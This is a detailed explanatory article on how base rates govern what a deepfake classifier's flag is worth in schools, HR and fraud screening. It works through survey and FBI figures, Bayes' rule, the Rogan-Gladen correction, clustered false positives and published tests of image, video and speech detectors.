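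Schools Week also describes a type of fake that few people would test. Thomas Michael, who helps to run child protection at a West Midlands school, found a deepfake video of himself throwing a bouquet at a wedding, with a caption implying that he talked to sixth-form girls. Pupils had been posting AI-generated memes to an anonymous TikTok account. When everyone recognises a video as a crude joke, the school needs to find out who made it and doesn't need a classifier. Pupils may therefore make many fakes even if few of the files a school tests are fake.

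Totals from child-protection hotlines have a similar limitation, because they don't count the genuine photographs that a school would be testing alongside the fakes. According to PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025. The increase is so large that growth in AI-made material probably explains part of it, but the total also rises when platforms search harder or one offender uploads thousands of images.

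### Real and fake intimate images

The surveys are more helpful when a school has an intimate image that someone says is fake. The relevant comparison is then between fake intimate images and real ones shared without consent, and the centre asked about both.

| Had heard of, at their school | Students, 2023–24 | Students, 2024–25 | Teachers, 2023–24 | Teachers, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic intimate images | 31% | 26% | 23% | 22% |
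| Deepfake intimate images | 15% | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| Either | 39% | 32% | 29% | 25% |

In both years, about twice as many students reported authentic images as deepfakes. If incidents of each type were equally well known and involved equal numbers of images, about a third of the intimate images going round schools would be fake: 15 / (31 + 15) = 33% in the first year and 12 / (26 + 12) = 32% in the second. The teachers' answers give 32% and 27%. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in an earlier Thorn survey, of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 in late 2023: 11% knew of peers who had used AI to make nudes of others, but other kinds of abuse involving digital images remained bigger problems.

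The drop from 15% to 12% among students is about two standard errors, before accounting for the weighting of the samples, so it may be due to chance. The tools for making such images have also improved since the summer of 2025, so an estimate of one third may now be too low.

A bigger difficulty is that disputed images are not a random sample of intimate images. Suppose 33 of 100 intimate images are fake, and everyone depicted in a fake says so. If a quarter of the people in the 67 real images also say theirs is fake, about 50 images are disputed and 66% of those are fake. If half of them do, the share is about 50%, and if all of them do, it is 33%. The base rate for disputed intimate images in a school is plausibly between a third and two-thirds, hundreds of times higher than the rate for screening.

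The survey answers also depend on what students believed, and a student who has heard that a picture is fake may have heard only a denial from the person shown. For example, anyone who believed the denial by the girl in Raffaela Spone's vaping clip would have counted a probably genuine video as a deepfake.

Nobody seems to have measured a similar ratio for recordings of misconduct at work, and the employment lawyer Tracey Diamond's impression that fabricated evidence is still uncommon is about the best guide available. HR may also learn less from a dispute than a school would. A girl in a real nude picture may be too frightened to say anything, but a manager whom an employee has recorded making sexual remarks has a strong reason to call the recording fake. If most guilty managers do so, most disputed recordings will be genuine, like the cleaner's.

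### Job applicants and impersonated executives

To find out how many job applicants use deepfakes, employers would have to verify the identity of everyone they interviewed, including those the classifier passed, and publish the results. The most widely circulated figure is a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. Profiles can also be fake because of an invented CV or a stolen name, so even an accurate forecast would not give the base rate of deepfakes in video interviews.

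Gartner also surveyed about 3,000 job candidates, and 6% admitted to interview fraud, meaning they had posed as someone else or had someone else pose as them. This figure is a measurement, but it relies on confessions and doesn't show how many candidates used deepfakes. A friend can sit an interview in the candidate's place without any software, and a deepfake classifier that labels that video real is correct, because it shows a real person.

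The official American figures on impersonation come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) concerned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

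IC3's analysts applied the AI label only if the complainant mentioned AI, as PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains. The count therefore leaves out victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic, and the FBI acknowledges that many don't. Some complainants may also have blamed AI for frauds that didn't involve it. The label covers uses of AI other than deepfakes too, such as a chatbot that writes a fraudster's emails.

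IC3's closest category to executive impersonation is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to divert a payment. It cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, and PPC Land reports that cases mentioning AI accounted for $30.3 million of that, or about 1%. Either most of these frauds still don't use AI or most victims don't notice it. IC3 also lists $362.9 million lost to employment fraud, but the victims are mainly people cheated by bogus employers, so the figure is a poor measure of fraud by fake applicants.

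These figures are shares of complaints or of money lost, but an employer that screens its calls needs the share of calls that are fake. A firm that holds 50,000 video meetings a year and receives one call from a cloned executive has a base rate of 0.002%. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video meeting in which every other participant was synthetic. A loss of that size may justify checking calls that involve payments, but any given flagged call is still very unlikely to be a deepfake fraud.

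### Correcting a count of flags

An institution that already runs a classifier can try to estimate its base rate from its own flags. The raw share of flagged recordings is the wrong number, because it includes genuine recordings that the classifier flagged by mistake and leaves out the fakes it missed. Write p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Fakes contribute p × d to the flagged share, and genuine recordings contribute (1 − p) × f:

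flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Rearranging gives the base rate:

p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They usually write it with the specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

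The two versions are identical. The top line removes the flags that the classifier would raise if there were no fakes, and the bottom line adjusts for the fakes it misses.

For example, an office tests 10,000 files and the classifier flags 244, or 2.44%. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the share of files that are fake is (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%. That is about 50 files, so the classifier flagged almost five times as many files as were fake. The next table repeats the calculation with different false positive rates, keeping the 244 flags and the detection rate the same.

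| False positive rate | Estimated true share | Estimated fakes in 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.17% | 217 |
| 1% | 1.62% | 162 |
| 2% | 0.50% | 50 |
| 2.4% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 2.5% | −0.07% | Below zero |

Raising the assumed false positive rate from 2% to 2.4% cuts the estimate from 50 fakes to 5. At 2.5% the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible, so either the assumed rate is too high for these files or chance produced slightly fewer flags than usual. The detection rate affects the estimate far less. With the false positive rate held at 2%, the estimated share of fakes is 0.76% if the classifier detects 60% of them and 0.45% if it detects 99%. When fakes are rare, nearly all the uncertainty about their number comes from not knowing exactly how often the classifier flags genuine files.

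A tester needs about 4,700 genuine recordings to measure a false positive rate of around 2% to within 0.4 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. Chance also affects the number of flags. Even if the office knew both error rates exactly, 244 flags in 10,000 files would be compatible with a true share of fakes anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.8%.

The genuine recordings must also resemble the ones that the office tests, and public research offers few that do. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 addressed a particular threat. Of those, 276 (71%) dealt with face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures, and 111 dealt with cloned voices, almost all in pre-recorded clips. One paper focused on sexual images that people make of their peers, one on fakes spread through private messages, and none on live calls.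 None of the 13 widely cited test collections that Raza examined covered live conditions or intimate images made by peers.

Raza then compared this research with the harms that had appeared, using FBI complaints, hotline figures, victim surveys and reported incidents. The largest harms were voice-cloning fraud and intimate images made by peers. In South Korea in August 2024, one wave of sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The video deepfakes that experts expected to swing the 2024 elections did not do so in any documented case.

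The comparison is rough. Raza sorted the papers by keywords, and the search found little from conferences on computer security and human-computer interaction, where some of the missing work may be. The harm figures are in different units, so they cannot be added up to calculate shares. But the imbalance in the research is too large for these problems to explain away. Part of it exists because researchers cannot freely share intimate images of real people and cannot lawfully collect sexual images of children at all. If a school uses an error rate from celebrity videos in the formula to correct flags on photos from a group chat, it will get a precise answer supported by little evidence.

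### Vendors' counts of detected deepfakes

The number of deepfakes a vendor reports detecting is usually the number of recordings its classifier flagged, including any false positives. A company that scans a million calls with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 10,000 of them even if every caller is genuine. If it scans five million calls the following year, it will flag about 50,000, and it could report a fivefold increase in deepfakes even if there were none in either year.

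Pindrop claims a false positive rate "below 1%" for its audio detector. If the detector flagged 0.8% of a customer's calls, it's possible under that claim that no calls were fake and every flag was a mistake. It's also possible that about 0.8% of the calls were fake and nearly every flag was right. The customer can't tell which from the number of flags.

A vendor could estimate how many of its flagged recordings are deepfakes by investigating a sample of them. If it investigated 100 chosen at random from 10,000 and confirmed 12 as deepfakes, the best estimate would be about 1,200 deepfakes among all those flagged, whatever the classifier's laboratory error rates were. Employers can do the same by asking a random sample of flagged job applicants to prove their identity in another way. This would mean contacting applicants whose interviews they had ended by claiming a technical problem.

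## What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

The office that tested 10,000 files received 244 flags. Suppose one of the flagged files is a phone video that a warehouse worker attached to a complaint, and the staff know nothing else about it. To judge how likely the video is to be fake, they need the classifier's predictive value, which is the share of flagged files that are fake. The easiest way to find it is to count how many of the 244 flagged files are fake.

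Of the 10,000 files, 50 are fake. At the 90% detection rate and 2% false positive rate used earlier, the classifier flags 45 of the fakes and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 genuine files, so 45 of its 244 flags, or 18%, are correct. The worker's video is therefore probably genuine, and an office that treated every flag as proof of forgery would be wrong more than four times in five. The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are 199 genuine files for every fake.

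Now suppose the office uses the same classifier only on recordings that someone disputes. It tests 100 of these, and 30 are fake, which is slightly below the range estimated earlier for disputed intimate images in schools. The classifier flags 27 of the 30 fakes and, on average, 1.4 of the 70 genuine recordings, so 95% of its flags (27 / 28.4) are right.

The table repeats both calculations for a weaker classifier, with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15%.

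| Classifier and files tested | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, 10,000 screened (50 fake) | 45 | 199 | 18% | 0.05% |
| Stronger, 100 disputed (30 fake) | 27 | 1.4 | 95% | 4% |
| Weaker, 10,000 screened (50 fake) | 30 | 1,493 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Weaker, 100 disputed (30 fake) | 18 | 10.5 | 63% | 17% |

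A flag from the weaker classifier on a disputed file is much more likely to be right than a flag from the stronger one in screening. In these examples, the choice of files matters more than the quality of the software. The comparison assumes that each classifier has the same error rates in both settings. This probably overstates the accuracy of targeted testing, because a disputed clip has often passed through several phones and apps.

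### Bayes' rule and the odds form

With p again for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the flagged share is p × d + (1 − p) × f. The part of it that comes from fakes is p × d, so

predictive value = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. For the 10,000 files, the numerator is 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.0045 and the denominator is 0.0045 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0244, so the result is again 18%.

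Writing the rule in odds separates what the classifier contributes from what the institution contributes. Odds compare the number of fakes with the number of genuine recordings. Among the flagged recordings, that ratio is p × d to (1 − p) × f, which is the ratio before the test, p to (1 − p), multiplied by d / f. The last factor is the likelihood ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

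The stronger classifier's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so a fake is 45 times as likely as a genuine recording to produce a flag. In screening, the odds that a recording is fake are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199, before the flag. The flag raises them to 45 to 199, which is a probability of 45 / (45 + 199) = 18%. For the disputed files, the odds start at 30 to 70 and rise to 1,350 to 70, which is 95%. The weaker classifier's likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, so its flags give odds of 4 to 199 in screening (2%) and 120 to 70 for disputed files (63%).

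A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio is greater than the number of genuine recordings for each fake. The stronger classifier meets this condition when more than about 1 in 46 recordings are fake, and the weaker one when more than 1 in 5 are. The firm that holds 50,000 video meetings a year and receives one call from a cloned executive would need a likelihood ratio of about 50,000. With a detection rate of 90%, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.0018%, or one false flag in roughly 55,000 genuine calls.

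### The same calculation for deepfake defences

Jia and colleagues consider a detector that flags 90% of synthetic media and wrongly flags 1% of real media. If 1% of the media are synthetic, only about 48% of the flagged items would be synthetic. They conclude that accuracy on a balanced test, where half the items are fake, is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make a similar calculation for 100,000 calls or other interactions in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. They count interventions, such as alerts, blocks or requests for verification, because detecting an impostor after the money has gone does not prevent the loss. In their example, the defence stops 90% of attacks with one intervention each and does not intervene in the rest.

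| Share of interactions that are attacks | Share of genuine interactions interrupted | Attacks stopped | Genuine interactions interrupted | Share of interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The top row is Jia and colleagues' example in different terms. When attacks become ten times rarer, the defence has to interrupt a tenth as many genuine interactions to keep its interventions equally trustworthy. The usual benchmark score, the area under the ROC curve, would not reveal the problem because it measures how well a detector's scores separate fakes from genuine recordings across all thresholds, which doesn't depend on how rare the fakes are. Ho, Khushu and Raza therefore want anyone who reports a predictive value to state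 the base rate and give results for a plausible range of base rates.

Their figures are hypothetical, but the effect also appears with measured error rates. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one image detector's flags would be right, compared with 13% for an ensemble of detectors with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high.

### What an unflagged result means

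When the stronger classifier screens the 10,000 files, it leaves 9,756 unflagged, and 5 of those are fake. An unflagged file therefore has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being fake. Before the test, the chance was already only 1 in 200, so most of the reassurance comes from fakes being rare.

An unflagged result gives the person depicted weaker protection among the disputed recordings. The stronger classifier misses 3 of the 30 fakes and correctly passes an average of 68.6 genuine recordings, so 4% of the unflagged files are fake. With the weaker classifier, 17% are fake. A school that used the weaker classifier and disciplined every student who appeared in an unflagged clip would be relying on a forgery in about one case in six, possibly one labeled "Authentic."

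The odds form also works for unflagged recordings, but the likelihood ratio is now the share of fakes that the classifier misses divided by the share of genuine recordings that it passes. For the stronger classifier, this is 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1, so an unflagged result cuts the odds of a fake to about a tenth. For the weaker one, it is 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47, so an unflagged result only roughly halves the odds.

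Jia and colleagues go further and argue that a failure to find manipulation is not evidence that a file is authentic, since the file may come from a generator that was not in the detector's training data. This is too strong as a general claim, because a tenfold cut in the odds is evidence, but it's right about files from such generators. If the classifier detects only 5% of a new generator's output, the ratio for those fakes is 0.95 / 0.98, or 0.97, and an unflagged result barely changes the odds that the file is one of them.

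### Testing the same people again and again

An employer that scans every video meeting tests the same people many times a year. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% per call, ten times lower than the "less than 1%" in Pindrop's *Detect deepfakes and impersonation in virtual meetings*. If errors are independent from call to call, an honest employee's chance of getting through 250 calls in a year without a flag is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%, so 22% of honest employees would receive at least one false flag. At a rate of 1% per call, 92% of them would.

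False alarms accumulate in the same way in breast screening. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. At an annual screen with standard digital mammography, 8.2% of women were called back for more tests although they had no cancer. Over ten annual screens, an estimated 56% of women would have at least one such false alarm. The formula for independent errors gives a similar figure, 1 − 0.918¹⁰ or 57%, but it is inaccurate for particular groups. Among women in their forties who had the newer three-dimensional scan every year, the ten-year figure was 31% for those with the least dense breasts and 67% for those with the densest.

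Errors can cluster much more tightly than that. If a firm's 400 employees each make 250 calls a year, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% per call wrongly flags about 100 of the 100,000 calls. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 88 people, most of whom receive only one. But if the classifier reacts to something about four particular employees and flags a tenth of their calls, each of the four receives about 25 false flags and nobody else receives any. The false positive rate per call is 0.1% in both cases, so the firm can't tell the two cases apart unless it counts flags per person.

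Noise-reduction software may be one reason false flags cluster on the same people. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, tested a widely used voice detector on genuine speech that enhancement software had cleaned up, and the detector labelled 82% of it fake. They warn that the noise removal built into conferencing software could have the same effect. The rate is probably lower on ordinary calls, since the detector's developers had fine-tuned it only on a collection from 2019 and several of the enhancement tools rebuild speech with generative models. Still, if an employee uses the same headset and software every day, any fault the equipment introduces will recur.

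The speaker's voice may also matter. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, estimated how much two detectors' scores would change if adjusted for the recording's resemblance to various other speakers. This sensitivity was typically 29 times higher for recordings one detector got wrong than for those it got right, and 52 times higher for the other detector. Dar and Ross describe the result as consistent with detectors relying on who is speaking, but not proof of it. Their caution is justified because the measure is designed in a way that makes it largest for scores near the threshold, where errors are common anyway. In their main test, it predicted errors only slightly better than distance from the threshold did. The errors they counted also included missed fakes as well as false flags.

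In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), both models tested had a false positive rate about five percentage points higher for female speakers than male speakers, even though the training data were balanced by gender.

Clustered false flags make honest people look guilty. A manager who sees 25 flags against one employee may treat them as 25 separate pieces of evidence, even though one faulty microphone could have caused them all. A job applicant with the same problem could fail interviews at every employer that uses the product and never find out why.

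### Confusing the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong

The chance that a flagged recording is genuine depends partly on how common fakes are among the recordings tested. For software with a 2% false positive rate, meaning it flags 2% of genuine recordings, that chance is 82% in the screening example and 5% among the disputed recordings. It would be 2% only if about 52% of the recordings tested were fake. An HR manager might confuse the two figures and tell a disciplinary panel that the 2% false positive rate means there is only a 2% chance that the warehouse worker's video is genuine.

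Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which means judging how likely something is from the evidence while ignoring how common it was to begin with. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the same mistake with programs that look for AI-written essays. Suppose a program flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are by AI, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are by AI, 95% of its flags are right. In that case, the share of AI essays flagged equals the share of flags that are right, which may help explain why confusing the two seems so natural to people who have seen a detector's results on a balanced test.

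It is easy to make the same error with a percentage score. Schnell's example is an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and takes it as the probability that a student cheated. Suppose a deepfake classifier's 98% is a correct probability for the collection its maker calibrated it on, in which half the recordings were fake. The odds of a fake there were 1:1 before the test and 98:2 after it, so a score of 98% has a likelihood ratio of 49. For one of the 10,000 screened files, that score raises the odds from 1:199 to 49:199, a probability of about 20% that the file is fake.

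### Whether counts help people reason

Experts make this mistake too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient was to have colon cancer after a positive screening test. The physicians knew that 0.3% of patients had the disease, that the test detected half of the cases and that its false positive rate was 3%. The right answer is about 5%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 physicians received the same information as natural frequencies (whole-number counts of patients), 16 found the right answer.

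Later experiments show the same effect, but in most of them it is smaller. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 results from 30 papers. On average, using counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026).

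*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found one reason people fail these problems even when given counts. Many converted the counts back into probabilities and then got confused. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that among 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

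Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some think the human mind adapted to tallying events and finds percentages unnatural. Others think counts make it easy to see which group is part of which, so a good diagram should work just as well. Fenwick and colleagues argue that people can learn several methods, and they cite evidence that training and visual aids improve results even with percentages. Both explanations for why counts help support showing the panel the 244 flagged files with the 45 fakes among them when an office explains a flag.

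The odds form has had less testing. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem in both forms. Ten people in 1,000 had a virus, and the test was positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990. With counts, 36% of students worked out that 8 of the 103 people who tested positive were infected. With odds and a likelihood ratio of 8, 22% got the equivalent answer. Odds did better when students had to combine two positive tests in a row, but only 11% succeeded, against 5% with counts.

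In that experiment, the students' most common mistake with counts was to give the detection rate as the answer. In the office's case, that would mean telling the panel that the worker's video is 90% likely to be fake. The students also rated the same test as more accurate when it was described by its likelihood ratio, so "multiplies the odds by 45" may impress a panel more than it should.

The problem also gave the students the base rate, which schools and employers don't have. It seems unwise to give staff a formula and expect them to apply it correctly under pressure. Someone with time to check the arithmetic should do the calculation beforehand, separately for screening and for disputed files, and state the results as counts for a range of plausible base rates.

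### Whether a low predictive value makes a classifier useless

Flags in screening are informative even though 82% of them are wrong. A flagged file is about 37 times as likely to be fake as a file picked at random (18% against 0.5%), and someone who examines the 244 flagged files will find 45 of the 50 fakes without opening the other 9,756. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work the examination takes and what happens during it to the people whose files were flagged.

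Doctors accept much lower predictive values. Ho, Bissell and colleagues report that American radiologists call back about 12% of the women they screen with digital mammography, and only 4.4% of the women called back turn out to have cancer. Few people would call mammography useless, because a callback leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, not directly to chemotherapy. The false alarms still cause anxiety and unnecessary procedures.

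Ho, Khushu and Raza apply similar reasoning to fraud, arguing that more false alarms are acceptable when the response is a callback before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. Even the worst row of their table, with 1,009 interventions for 9 attacks stopped, may be worthwhile. If each intervention is a five-minute call to a known number, the total is about 84 hours of work, a small expense if the attacks would have cost anything like Arup's $25 million. They also suggest checking only when someone asks for something valuable, which excludes many genuine interactions and so raises the base rate. In hiring, the equivalent might be to check identity once, before making an offer. They cite a 2026 Japanese case in which a suspected deepfake applicant withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person.

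The objection is much stronger when nobody can check the flag independently. A finance clerk can ring the executive back, but HR has nobody to ring about what the hotel manager said to the cleaner when they were alone. If her recording were flagged in a routine scan of complaint files, HR would have an 18% chance that it was fake, a frightened witness and no obvious way to settle the matter. The objection is also right about any process in which the flag alone is enough to harm someone. The interviewer who invents a technical fault and hangs up is rejecting an applicant when the flag was only a reason to ask for identification. At a predictive value of 18%, she would turn away more than four real applicants for every impostor.

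## How often genuine recordings are flagged as fake

The office in the earlier examples could work out how often its flags were right because it knew its classifier's false positive rate. A real office has to take that rate from a test, and independent tests have found classifiers that flagged none of the genuine items and others that flagged all of them. King (2026), a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, concludes in the review *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that every speech deepfake detector will label some genuine speech as fake. The share flagged in a test depends on the software and on which genuine recordings the testers chose, and most tests include very few genuine recordings.

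### Photographs

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of free software: AI classifiers, which return a verdict and a score, and forensic tools, which map an image's noise and compression for a person to interpret. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the classifiers on 60 genuine and 90 fake images, and the forensic tools on a different set of 37 genuine and 63 fake images. One investigator also judged the 150 images used for the classifiers by eye, without knowing which were fake.

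| Tool | Type | Genuine images flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 4 of 60 (7%) | 48% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 5 of 60 (8%) | 52% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 5 of 60 (8%) | 70% |
| Forensically | Forensic | 11 of 37 (30%) | 83% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 16 of 37 (43%) | 84% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 23 of 37 (62%) | 87% |
| Investigator | Eyesight and zoom | 4 of 60 (7%) | 94% |

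InVID & WeVerify flagged 87% of fake photos and 62% of genuine ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If a photo had a 50% chance of being fake, a flag would raise that to only 58%. FaceOnLive's ratio is about 8. The investigator did best, with 94% of all judgments right, but this was one trained person judging images taken largely from research collections.

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on 79 fakes chosen to be difficult and 21 genuine images, which were ordinary selfies, portraits and snapshots. Of the 100 images, 78 were tiny, at most 256 pixels on the longer side. Three of the five commercial services flagged none of the genuine images, Reality Defender flagged 2 and Neural Defend flagged 3. The 24 free detectors flagged between 0 and 20 of the 21 genuine images, and the typical one flagged 7 or 8. Six of the seven general-purpose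 chat models flagged two genuine images or fewer, but GLM-5.2 flagged all 21.

In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial tools on images and three on video. The test files had circulated on social media, and some of the genuine ones were pictures wrongly called deepfakes, so they resemble disputed files more than selfies do. The published tables give accuracy and a "false acceptance rate" (FAR), but no false positive rate.

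FAR is the share of fakes that a tool accepts as real, although the commentary on one tool treats a high FAR as a tendency to mistake real videos for fakes. One chat model called everything fake and had a FAR of 0%, but it would have been 100% if FAR measured genuine items wrongly flagged. Because that model called everything fake, its accuracy equals the share of items that were fake. It was right about 86.21% of 232 images and 81.50% of 173 videos, so there were 200 fake images, 141 fake videos and 32 genuine items of each kind. The description of the methods gives 18 genuine images and 27 genuine videos, but those totals don't fit the percentages in the tables.

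A tool's false positives are its total errors minus the fakes it missed. Hive, for example, was wrong about 38 images. Its FAR of 18.5% means it missed 37 fakes, so it flagged one genuine image as fake. The last two columns of the next table use this calculation, which works for six of the nine image tools.

| Tool | Genuine images flagged, Deshmukh and colleagues | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged, Lin and colleagues (derived) | Fakes caught |
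|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 2 of 21 | 84% | 4 of 32 | 94% |
| Hive | 0 of 21 | 30% | 1 of 32 | 82% |
| Neural Defend | 3 of 21 | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TruthScan | 0 of 21 | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sightengine | 0 of 21 | 25% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI or Not | Not tested | Not tested | 1 of 32 | 88% |
| Is It AI | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 31 | 88% |
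| Winston | Not tested | Not tested | 2 of 32 | 57% |
| Deepfake Detector | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 32 | 42% |

Reality Defender flagged 6 of 53 genuine images across the two tests, or about 11%, and Hive flagged 1 of 53. But in NewsGuard's audit, Hive labelled 4 of 15 retouched news photographs (27%) as AI-generated. The software may have changed between tests, but the choice of genuine photographs probably explains more of the difference. A school cannot assume that a rate measured on clean snapshots applies to pictures that students have filtered and forwarded.

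### Why accuracy hides false positives

In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, GLM-5.2 flagged all 21 genuine images as fake and was still 71% accurate, while Hive flagged none of them and was 45% accurate. GLM-5.2 scored higher because 79 of the 100 images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate. One of the free detectors was 81% accurate, although it flagged 19 of the genuine images.

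If only 1% of the images were fake and the error rates stayed the same, the ranking would reverse, with Hive's accuracy at 99.3% and GLM-5.2's at 0.9%.

Lin and colleagues also ran twelve detectors from academic research on the images where software could find a face. The published percentages fit a set of 173 fakes and 15 genuine images. By the same derivation, these detectors flagged between 6 and all 15 of the genuine images as fake. F3Net, which had the highest accuracy on images at 89%, flagged all 15.

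Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, took the unusual step of showing six open-source detectors nothing but genuine photographs. The pictures came from three public collections, one of which holds more than 13,000. Most of the detectors gave many of them scores close to 1, the "deepfake" end of the scale. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, show these results as charts without giving false positive rates. But they then mixed the photographs with face swaps and published each detector's accuracy (A) and F1 score (F), an average of the detection rate and the predictive value that falls sharply if either is low. If the set was half genuine and half fake, as their method implies, the two figures determine both error rates:

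detection rate = F × (1 − A) / (1 − F)

false positive rate = detection rate + 1 − 2A

SBI, the detector that best separated one face-swap program's fakes from genuine photographs, had an accuracy (A) of 0.697 and an F1 score (F) of 0.766. Its detection rate is therefore 0.766 × 0.303 / 0.234 = 0.992, and its false positive rate is 0.992 + 1 − 1.394 = 0.598, or about 60%. The results for a second face-swap program also give 60%, as expected, because the genuine photographs were the same. Across the six detectors, the false positive rates calculated this way range from about 48% to 92%.

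MAT, the detector at the top of that range, flagged roughly 99% of the genuine photographs in one collection, even though it scored a random fake higher than a random genuine photograph about 90% of the time. Nearly every image scored above the default threshold of 0.5, so a different threshold might have fixed this. A good benchmark score can therefore hide the problem too. These are research models, some of them several years old, and a commercial service would probably do better. But anyone can download them, and a school's IT department looking for a free tool might well use one.

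### Video and live calls

Commercial tools did much worse on video in the tests by Lin and colleagues. AI or Not misclassified 43 of the 173 videos. It missed 24 fakes, so the other 19 errors were genuine videos flagged as fake, or 59% of the 32 genuine videos. It flagged only 1 of 32 genuine images. Hive flagged only 3 of the 32 genuine videos but missed 93 of the 141 fakes. Both tools were less accurate on video than a program that called every video fake would be. The third video tool, Incode, rejected some files, so the number of genuine videos it flagged can't be reliably calculated from its percentages.

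Video is harder partly because each video gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. For the academic detectors, Lin and colleagues took ten frames from each video. If any frame scored above 0.5, they averaged only the frames above 0.5, so a single suspicious frame was enough to flag the whole video. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine frames would flag 65% of genuine videos (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if its errors were independent. The figures imply that the twelve detectors each flagged between 21 and 28 of the 28 genuine videos. For photographs, the highest-scoring face determined the score for the whole picture, so a class photo with thirty faces would give a detector thirty chances to make a mistake.

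A live monitor that alerts the interviewer after any one suspicious moment would have the same weakness, and an hour-long interview contains far more than ten frames. Requiring several suspicious moments in a row can reduce the problem, but it won't help if a bad camera makes the video look suspicious throughout the call.

Few independent measurements exist for live video. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a prototype that checks whether a caller's eyes move as a real person's do in a two-person conversation. The prototype was 82.5% accurate on calls collected with a purpose-built app. If half of those calls were genuine, the false positive rate could be from zero to 35%. Even a rate in the middle of that range would be much too high for screening job applicants.

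### Speech

The best recent figure for a commercial voice detector comes from *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026). They sent 100 genuine English clips to an unnamed detector, and it flagged 4 as fake. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar clips could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%.

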